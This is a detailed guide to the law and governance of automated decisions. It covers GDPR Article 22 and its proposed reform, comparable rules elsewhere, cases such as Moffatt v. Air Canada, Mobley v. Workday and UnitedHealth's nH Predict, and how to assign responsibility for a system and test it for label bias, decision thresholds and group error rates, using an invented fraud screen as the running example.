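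The fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the number of drivers. PPC Land puts Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025 at about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of turnover, here about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed 1.85%. According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the violations, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The amount could well change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that companies had overturned or were contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then.

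### Whether the rules have changed

The EU may amend Article 22 but has not yet done so. The European Commission proposed a new version on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law (tracked in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The new version would replace the prohibition with a list of conditions under which an organisation may decide by automated means alone. In *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), the campaign group EDRi objects that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions.

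"Forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" literally permit the same decisions, but the wording matters in doubtful cases because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The change to the meaning of "necessary" in the exception for contracts matters more in practice. A lender with 50 applications a week could have its staff read them all, so on a strict reading, automation isn't necessary. Under the Commission's text, an organisation could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

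PPC Land thinks the Uber case would have looked different under that text. The text might have given Uber a better argument that automatic blocks were necessary for its contracts with drivers, but it would not have changed the AP's separate finding that Uber told drivers too little.

The member states prefer a smaller change. In April 2026 the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) set out a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, and deals with "necessary" in a recital, the explanatory text before the articles of an EU law. The recital follows the Commission in accepting that automation need not be the only possible way to decide. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on the final text can begin once the European Parliament also adopts a position, which it had not done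 by early November, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Until the EU adopts a new text, deployers should sort their decisions under the existing one.

The United Kingdom has already replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles keep the two tests of scope, a significant effect and the absence of meaningful human involvement. An organisation may now make decisions that meet both tests on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, if it provides safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation can therefore sort its decisions in much the same way in France and the UK, but a solely automated refusal that needs one of three exceptions in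 France may need only the safeguards in the UK.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026, and it was still under consultation in June. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the ICO will withdraw the previous version once it has finalised the new one, and the guidance will later feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The articles bind organisations in the meantime. A deployer that relies on the draft to decide what counts as meaningful involvement should note this in the inventory entry and check the entry again when the final text appears.

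### How other laws draw the line

Laws differ most over what happens if a person really makes the decision with the computer's help.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Effects that count | If a person really decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that use personal data | Legal or similarly significant | Not covered | In application; amendment under negotiation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Organisations that use personal data | Legal or similarly significant | Not covered | In force; guidance in draft |
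| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Listed uses, including hiring, credit and public benefits | Usually still covered | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy act | Lending and other financial services, housing, education, work, healthcare | Not covered | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Australia's disclosure rule | Federal agencies and most larger businesses | Significant effect on rights or interests | Covered if the program's part is substantial and direct | Applies from 10 December 2026 |
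| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Any effect, in four levels | Still covered | In force since 2019 |

Deployers in the EU, Britain and California can thus take a decision out of these rules by having a person make it. That protects people if the person considers each decision carefully, but it also gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. California's regulators addressed this by recognising human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

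The **EU AI Act** works from a list of uses that includes filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Most systems for these uses remain on the list even if a person signs every decision. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome, but not for one that profiles people. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the EU postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 in the AI part of the Omnibus package, which it adopted on 29 June 2026. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would fall outside it.

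A list is easier to apply than the phrase "similarly significant", but it leaves gaps. For example, California's list omits insurance, while the AI Act includes the pricing of life and health insurance. California's rules do cover independent contractors, so a driver suspended by a platform there could be protected without proving that she is an employee.

In **Colorado**, SB 26-189 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order limits the state's enforcement of it. The order does not repeal the law, so a deployer with customers or staff in Colorado should still mark the affected entries, and record the order and the date its lawyers last checked it. Colorado's earlier AI statute, SB 24-205 of 2024, covered any AI system that was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing, even if a person made the final decision. It therefore included decision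 support, which California leaves out.

**Australia** will require organisations to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes or substantially and directly contributes to, and what kinds of personal information the program uses. Even simple programs count, so the rule could cover a spreadsheet and would cover the income averaging used in Robodebt. But the rule only requires disclosure, so a government could run a similar scheme and comply by describing it accurately. Officials would at least be unable to keep the scheme secret, as they did with Robodebt.

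**Canada** sorts decisions into four levels, while the other laws set a single threshold. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines the system's level. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are reversible and brief. Level II decisions have moderate impacts that are likely to be reversible in the short term. Level III decisions have high impacts that are difficult to reverse, and level IV decisions have very high impacts that are irreversible. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

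The grading lets any deployer apply stronger controls where the potential harm is greater. A parking permit and a deportation both affect legal rights, but a deportation needs closer review. The grading's weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system. An official who expects refused claimants to appeal successfully may call a refusal reversible, even though many of them will never appeal.

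### Sorting four systems

The following systems are invented, and the results hold only for the way each organisation uses them.

| System | Decision about a person? | Significant effect? | Does a person really take part? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranking | Yes | Yes, work | For some applicants | Solely automated for those whom nobody reads |
| Credit score | Yes, if the lender relies heavily on it | Yes, credit | Depends on the lender | One entry each for bureau and lender |
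| Fraud suspicion | Yes | Yes, money or income | Only afterwards | Solely automated |
| Appointment reminder | No | – | – | One line in the inventory |

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 40 CVs. For those 40, the software is decision support. The recruiter never sees the other 360, so their refusals are solely automated, even though a person chose whom to interview. Employers often describe the whole system as decision support, based on how it treats the 40. That description would be accurate if the recruiter read all 400 CVs and used the ranking only to choose where to start, but the software would still be high-risk under the AI Act because it evaluates job applicants.

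The credit score needs entries in two organisations' inventories. The lender lists the loan refusal, and the bureau lists the score. The bureau also has to find out how its customers use the score, since it may be one factor among many at one bank and the sole basis for the decision at another. Unless the bureau asks, it cannot know whether Article 22 applies to it, and in practice it would be safer to assume that it does.

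A deployer should not rely on a legal list to sort its decisions, as the fraud screen shows. The AI Act's entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's screen for suspicious accounts would probably not count as high-risk. But the invented screen still cuts off 4,950 honest customers from their money each month, and Article 22 has no such exception. If a platform used the same model to suspend drivers, it would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act's entry for systems that monitor workers or end their contracts. In both cases, the company should classify the screen as significant and solely automated. To change that classification, it would need a reviewer to examine each flag before the suspension, which by the earlier estimate takes 975 hours a month.

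A clinic's appointment reminder system sends every patient the same text message two days before a visit. A patient who gets no message may miss the visit, but ordinary IT monitoring can deal with such failures because the system makes no decisions about individual patients. If the supplier adds a feature that predicts which patients will not turn up, and the clinic starts double-booking their appointments, those patients wait longer or get less time with the doctor. The clinic is now making decisions about care and needs a full entry for them in its list of decisions, although the product has the same name and may cost the same.

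## Deciding who answers for each decision

The inventory entry for the invented fraud screen has a line for the decision owner, but naming someone there achieves little if that person can't change anything. Suppose one of the 4,950 honest customers loses access to her wages and asks who is responsible. The supplier's sales manager says his company only provides a score and the buyer set the threshold. The head of payments fraud says the supplier tested the model. The reviewer says she had dozens of cases to review and this one had a score of 0.97. The reviewer's manager says a person checks every suspension and the monthly totals look normal.

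All of them may be telling the truth. Each controls part of the process and can point to someone who controls another part, so responsibility becomes harder to assign as the decision passes from provider to deployer, reviewer and manager. Three North American cases test whether such replies hold up: a claim against a company over its own chatbot, a lawsuit against a supplier, and a lawsuit about how freely an insurer's staff could depart from an algorithm's estimate.

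### A company and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

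Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. His order of 14 February 2024, the latest ruling in the case, required the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

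The Air Canada decision is a weak precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal that had limited evidence. Air Canada, represented by an employee, supplied neither the contract terms it relied on nor any information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development, since earlier law had dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools. But a higher court is unlikely to let a company deny responsibility for its own website.

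### A supplier sued as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He alleges that its recommendation system had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning that it put some groups at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended this. Four other plaintiffs over 40 have joined him. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

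Workday was not the employer, so Mobley needed another basis for suing it. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent, because they might have delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The ruling that let the case continue came in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

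At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The court has therefore not found that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated against anyone.

On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed collectively, which allowed other applicants to join. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday had said about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the period. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. After the two sides exchange evidence, Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for a joint case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward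 as Age Claim Class Action*.

The latest ruling, on 6 March 2026, addressed Workday's request to dismiss parts of the newest complaint. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks the ruling changed little. If Mobley eventually wins, rejected applicants will have a second organisation to sue, and employers will keep their own duties under discrimination law.

### Staff with a target tied to an algorithm

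UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to public insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay. A naviHealth program called nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing her with others in a database of 6 million patients.

*Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), the Pulitzer Prizes' reprint of reporting for the health news outlet STAT, describes internal documents that tied employees' performance goals to this estimate. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of all of a case manager's patients. If the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay about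 101. If one of them needed five extra days, the other nine would have to stay about four fewer days in total than predicted.

naviHealth told STAT that the target was one of several measures and that it did not apply it to any individual patient's care. This is compatible with the arithmetic, because a target for the total can put pressure on a case manager without fixing anyone's date of discharge. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth dismissed her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

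The company also says that its doctors make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the program partly to help choose when to review a patient's need for care.

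Ross and Herman found records of a 2019 case in which a naviHealth doctor cited the program's estimate of 16.6 days in asserting that a patient no longer qualified for care. That was before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and the patient had a different insurer, so the case does not prove what UnitedHealth's doctors did later. Even if doctors decide every denial independently, coordinators influence which files reach them and with what recommendation. Coordinators may approve more days, but they risk missing their targets each time they do, so they have less freedom than their job description suggests.

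Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who departed from the program's projections. In February 2025 Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue, which are based on UnitedHealth's written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had paid for.

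No court has yet found that nH Predict denied anyone care. In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota expressly left that question for later. She ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's goals, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, the coordinators' performance reviews, and the work of its internal AI Review Board, and to name the board's members. She also cited a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, but only to decide which documents were relevant. NaviHealth took over the reviews when the program came into use, so it is impossible to tell from the increase alone which of the two caused it.

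In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Blaming the nearest person

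Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and so protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. All 228 people on board died. Much of the public blame went to the pilots, who did make serious mistakes. But automation had also left them little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, and then returned control to them in an emergency. Elish's case histories show that operators can take much of the blame for failures that automation contributed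 to, but not how often this happens.

The reviewer in the invented fraud example is in a similar position. If she releases an account that turns out to be a fraudster's, her name is on the release, but if she confirms a wrong suspension, she can say that the model flagged it. She therefore has a personal reason to confirm flags, even if the company tells her to use her judgement. To avoid using her as a crumple zone, the company should hold her responsible only for what she had the information, time and authority to prevent.

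### Whether learning systems leave nobody responsible

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias makes the more radical argument that it would be unfair to blame anyone for some of a learning system's actions. In his view, we can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control. A learning system follows rules that it derived from data. Its makers did not write those rules and its operators can't predict them, so for some actions nobody has enough knowledge and control to be held responsible.

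Deborah Johnson replies in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap depends on human choices. People decide how to design these systems, whether to use them, and who must answer for the results. They can refuse to deploy a system that nobody could answer for.

Johnson has the better argument for most automated decisions. The company in the invented example can't predict which honest customers the screen will suspend, but proper testing would show that it suspends about 5% of them. A manager who sees this figure and launches the screen anyway has chosen to accept about 4,950 wrong suspensions a month. He may have good reasons for launching it, but he can't claim that the error rate was unexpected.

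Matthias's argument is stronger when careful testing could not have revealed the fault. Suppose fraudsters learn to get an honest competitor's account suspended by sending it suspicious payments. It may be unfair to blame the manager for the first few cases. The company can still explain what happened, restore the accounts and pay for the losses, even if no one was at fault. The law won't always require it to. Rivers ruled against Air Canada partly because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a more careful airline might have won. A company can close this gap by promising in its terms to compensate customers for wrong suspensions regardless of fault.

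Johnson's reply also assumes that somebody chose to deploy the system. If a supplier's update adds a risk score and staff gradually start to follow it, it may be that nobody made that choice. The remedy is a rule that no system may make or shape significant decisions until a named person has signed for it.

### Appointing the decision owner

Each kind of decision needs exactly one owner, because two owners can each wait for the other to act. The owner should run the part of the business that benefits from the decisions and be senior enough to accept the consequences of stopping them. For the hypothetical fraud screen, this is the head of payments fraud. A data scientist usually lacks the authority, and a compliance officer who owned the decisions would end up checking her own work. If the lending department uses the same score to refuse overdrafts, the head of lending owns those refusals.

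Before she accepts, the owner should make sure that she can

- stop the screen at once, without asking anyone;
- see the test results, the complaints and the supplier's notices;
- reject a new version of the model; and
- pay for enough reviewers.

If the company refuses any of these, she should decline the role, and the company should appoint the more senior manager who has these powers. Otherwise the company has only moved the blame up a level, to someone who still lacks enough control over the decisions.

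The owner also has a reason to keep the screen running, since her results depend on how much fraud it stops. In Robodebt, officials who expected large savings went ahead despite a damning test result. The company should therefore also let someone with different incentives, such as the head of complaints, pause the screen, and should require the chief risk officer's consent to restart it. The owner needs a deputy for nights and holidays, because the screen suspends accounts then too.

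### Writing down the duties

The provider should test the model and disclose its limits. The deployer must decide whether the model is good enough for its own customers, staff the review, and correct mistakes. Reviewers judge individual cases. The board decides how much harm is acceptable and pays for the controls. The table lists the specific duties for the invented fraud screen and the one person who answers for each.

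| Duty (invented fraud screen) | Who does the work | Who answers for it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure errors before sale and before each update | Supplier's data scientists | Supplier's product director | Test report for each version |
| Approve the model, threshold and error limits | Company's fraud analysts | Head of payments fraud | Signed approval with conditions |
| Judge each suspended account | Reviewers | The reviewer who took the case | Result and reason |
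| Keep reviews within 48 hours | Fraud operations manager | Head of payments fraud | Daily length of the queue |
| Pause the screen when it exceeds its limits | Owner, deputy or head of complaints | Head of payments fraud | Time and reason |
| Restart the screen | Fraud analysts | Chief risk officer | Signed consent |
| Explain suspensions and handle complaints | Complaints staff, with the supplier's help | Head of complaints | Reply and date |
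| Limit the harm and fund the controls | Board's risk committee | Committee chair | Minutes |

Reviewers answer for their judgement of the files they read, but not for the model's error rate or a shortage of staff. The company can test the table by following one real complaint through it and asking everyone named in it to do their part. It may find, for example, that the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, so nobody can explain an older suspension.

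### What Article 26 requires of deployers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). This rules out, at least on paper, a reviewer who is not allowed to overturn a result.

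According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, manage the data they put into it, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell the provider and the authorities about risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives, and public authorities must register the system. Deployers must also tell people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions, and cooperate with regulators.

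These duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, eight months later than for uses on the Act's high-risk list, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* explains that a deployer can also take on the provider's heavier duties, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it.

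Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so a company could comply without naming one person who answers for the outcomes. A company whose system is probably not high-risk, like the invented fraud screen, can still use the article as a checklist and name such a person as well.

### Terms to agree with the supplier

A deployer needs the supplier's help to carry out several of these duties, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It should ask for test results that show the rates of both kinds of error, the base rate in the test data and how results differ between groups of people. A claim of "95% accurate" is not enough, since it is also true of the invented screen. The contract should also let the deployer test the model on its own cases and share the results with its auditors.

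The supplier should give notice, say 30 days, before every change to the model, and keep the old version available until the deployer has tested the new one. Without this term, the head of payments fraud could be answering for a model she has never approved.

The contract should also give the deployer access to the log of each decision. Six months is often too short to keep these logs. Rivers decided Moffatt's claim 15 months after the conversation with the chatbot, and the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce some records going back to January 2017. It is sensible to keep logs for as long as people can bring a claim, within the limits of data protection law.

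The supplier should also help with complaints by naming a contact, explaining a disputed score within a fixed number of days, and helping to find others affected by the same fault. The deployer may not need the source code for this. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to make UnitedHealth disclose the code of nH Predict, but ordered it to produce documents on how the program worked and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions.

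Suppliers often want a clause stating that the company using the software makes all decisions. Mobley's case suggests that courts may look instead at what the software does. The supplier and the company can agree on who pays for a mistake, but the company still has to answer the suspended customer, who never signed their contract. A small company may be unable to negotiate these terms with a large supplier. It can log the scores itself and run its own tests, but if that isn't enough, it should not use the product for significant decisions.

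### What the board should see

Directors can't judge individual suspensions, but they can ask for figures that show whether the controls work. A monthly report on the invented fraud screen might include these.

| Figure | Invented month |
|---|---|
| Accounts suspended | 5,850, or 195 a day |
| Share reviewed before suspension | 0% |
| Share reviewed within 48 hours | 96% |
| Longest wait for a review | 5 days |
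| Suspensions reversed by reviewers | 1,755, or 30% |
| Wrong suspensions in a random sample | 169 of 200, or about 85% |
| Daily review capacity | 200 cases |
| Changes to the model | 1 update |

The directors can see that the 96% is less reassuring than it looks by comparing the random sample with the share of suspensions that reviewers reversed. Reviewers should have reversed about 4,950 suspensions but reversed only 1,755, so at least 3,195 honest customers remained locked out after a person had looked at their accounts.

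The report should also list the targets managers set for reviewers, since a board that sees only the formal procedure would miss a target like naviHealth's. It should give each reviewer's workload too. One naviHealth case manager told Ross and Herman that her list of 27 patients had recently grown to 40 in one week, and that it was impossible to handle them all properly.

The board also needs to know what happens when flags exceed review capacity. The invented company can review 200 cases a day and normally gets 195. If flags double to 390 a day, the queue grows by 190 a day and passes 400 cases, or two days' work, during the third day. From then on, the company can't keep its promise to review new cases within 48 hours. After ten days, 1,900 customers are waiting, about 1,600 of them honest if the mix of cases has not changed. A customer suspended at that point will wait nine and a half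 days for a review.

If nobody has planned for this, reviewers will probably rush, or the queue will grow while accounts stay suspended. The company could instead release accounts that have waited too long, raise the threshold, or stop the screen. For example, the board might decide that once 400 cases are waiting, the screen must stop suspending accounts and hold only large outgoing payments until the reviewers catch up. This would let some fraud through, so the directors should agree beforehand on how much they will accept.

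## Testing a system before it decides about anyone

Before the head of payments fraud approves the screen in the invented example, she needs to know whether the decision is lawful and its purpose sound, whether the model predicts the right thing, how often it is wrong and about whom, and whether it works in a trial that has no effect on customers. The first two questions take the least work to answer, and a bad answer to either makes the other tests pointless.

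### The law and the purpose

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court decided that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. Accuracy tests would not have revealed this, because the court objected to the legislation.

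The company's lawyers should state in writing which law allows it to use the data, whether it may make the decision automatically, and whether discrimination law permits each input. They also need the power to stop the project, since the officials behind Robodebt went ahead despite having legal doubts on file.

Someone has to decide whether a system should use certain inputs, even if they predict well. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, mentions an Austrian algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers using, among other things, their gender and care obligations. A mother may well take longer to find work, partly because employers avoid hiring mothers. Measuring accuracy won't settle whether an agency should use that fact against her or to give her more help, because that depends on what the tiers are for.

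The decision owner should also compare the system with simpler alternatives. In the fraud example, holding large outgoing payments for a day might prevent most of the losses without cutting anyone off from their wages.

### Whether the model predicts the right thing

A model learns to predict the outcome recorded in its training data, which developers call the label. The label is often a stand-in for what the organisation cares about, and the difference between the two can harm some people much more than others.

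The best-documented example comes from American healthcare, where hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for this extra help, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

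Among patients with risk scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm did not use race. It was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients received less care, and their care cost $1,801 a year less, so accurate predictions of cost understated their needs.

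A tester who compared the forecasts with actual costs would have passed this algorithm. The researchers found the fault because they also compared the scores with the patients' health. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

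They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at predicting cost. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

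The doctors' judgement did little to correct the fault. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the finding. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on data, and Obermeyer and colleagues only hoped that the manufacturer would include such improvements in a future version.

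In October 2019, two New York state departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. They called the results unlawful and told Optum to stop using it or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth had responded to the study by saying that the model was highly predictive of cost and that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered more. The model did predict cost well, but relying on cost was the problem. The enrolment figures are evidence against the claim about doctors' knowledge.

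Other deployers can copy this test by writing down what they want to know, listing the recorded outcomes that could stand in for it, and checking who would be selected under each. They may not need many records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three health labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, though the method's developers ran that evaluation themselves.

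In hiring, the label is often whether the employer picked the candidate in the past. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an internal Amazon tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". For the fraud screen, the label should be what investigators established, never whether the customer complained.

### How sure the system must be before it acts

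A model designed to predict the right outcome will still be wrong about some people, so the deployer has to decide how likely fraud must be before it suspends an account. Let *p* be the probability that an account is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of suspending an honest customer (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of missing a fraud (a false negative). In this simple version, correct decisions cost nothing.

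Suspending the account is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving it open costs *p* × C_FN. Suspension is the cheaper choice if

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN.

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrongful suspension costs €400 and a missed fraud costs €100. The company should then suspend an account only if the probability of fraud exceeds 400 / 500, or 80%. The invented screen's precision is 15.4%, because 900 of the 5,850 accounts it flags each month are fraudulent. Suspending all of them would prevent 900 × €100 = €90,000 of fraud a month but do 4,950 × €400 = €1.98 million of harm.

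A flag can still justify a review. If a review always catches fraud in time, it prevents an average of 15.4% × €100, or about €15, in losses per flag, so a ten-minute review is worth doing if it costs less than that. The screen should therefore send flagged accounts to a reviewer, and each account should stay open unless the reviewer finds evidence that raises the probability of fraud above 80%.

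Only 15.4% of the accounts that score above the screen's threshold of 0.90 are fraudulent, so a score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% probability of fraud. To find out what the scores mean, testers sort past cases into score bands and count the confirmed frauds in each.

| Score (invented test results) | Accounts | Fraudulent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 4,500 | 300 | 6.7% |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 1,000 | 280 | 28.0% |
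| Above 0.99 | 350 | 320 | 91.4% |
| All flagged | 5,850 | 900 | 15.4% |

On these figures, the company could defend immediately suspending the top 350 accounts, even though that would suspend 30 honest customers. The other 5,500 accounts should go to a reviewer instead.

The cost estimates need as much scrutiny as the model. If the company counts only €15 of staff time for each wrongful suspension and ignores the customer's missed rent, the bar falls to 15 / 115, or 13%, and the same screen passes. If instead a missed fraud costs €5,000, the bar falls to 7.4%, so there is reason to treat large payments differently from ordinary accounts. Someone who represents customers, such as the head of complaints, should therefore help set the figures before anyone sees the test results.

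### Error rates for different groups

An average can hide a group that the system treats much worse than others. Some deployers have never checked for this. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency said that it had never audited its model for bias.

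"Treating groups equally" has several meanings, which can conflict. Suppose 2% of customers in group A are fraudsters, but only 0.5% in group B. A fraud screen works equally well on both groups, catching 90% of fraudsters and wrongly flagging 5% of honest customers.

| Invented groups of 20,000 customers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 400 | 100 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 360 | 90 |
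| Honest customers flagged | 980 | 995 |
| Share of all customers flagged | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Precision | 26.9% | 8.3% |

An honest customer runs the same 5% risk in either group, but a flag in group B is wrong far more often. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision shows why. With base rate *b*, share *s* of fraudsters caught and share *f* of honest customers wrongly flagged,

precision / (1 − precision) = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*s* / *f*).

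If *s* and *f* are the same in both groups and *b* differs, precision has to differ too. To raise group B's precision to 26.9% while catching 90% of the group's fraudsters, the screen would have to flag only 1.2% of the group's honest customers. Honest customers in group A would then be four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The groups can match on all three measures only if their base rates are equal or the screen never flags an honest customer.

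The deployer must therefore choose which measure matters most. If a flag leads straight to a suspension, the rate of wrong flags among honest customers seems the best choice, because they suffer the harm. If a flag only opens an inquiry, precision matters more than it does for suspensions, because reviewers who know that flags in group B are usually wrong can take that into account. The owner should record the choice and the reason before the test, or she may be tempted afterwards to pick whichever measure gives the best result.

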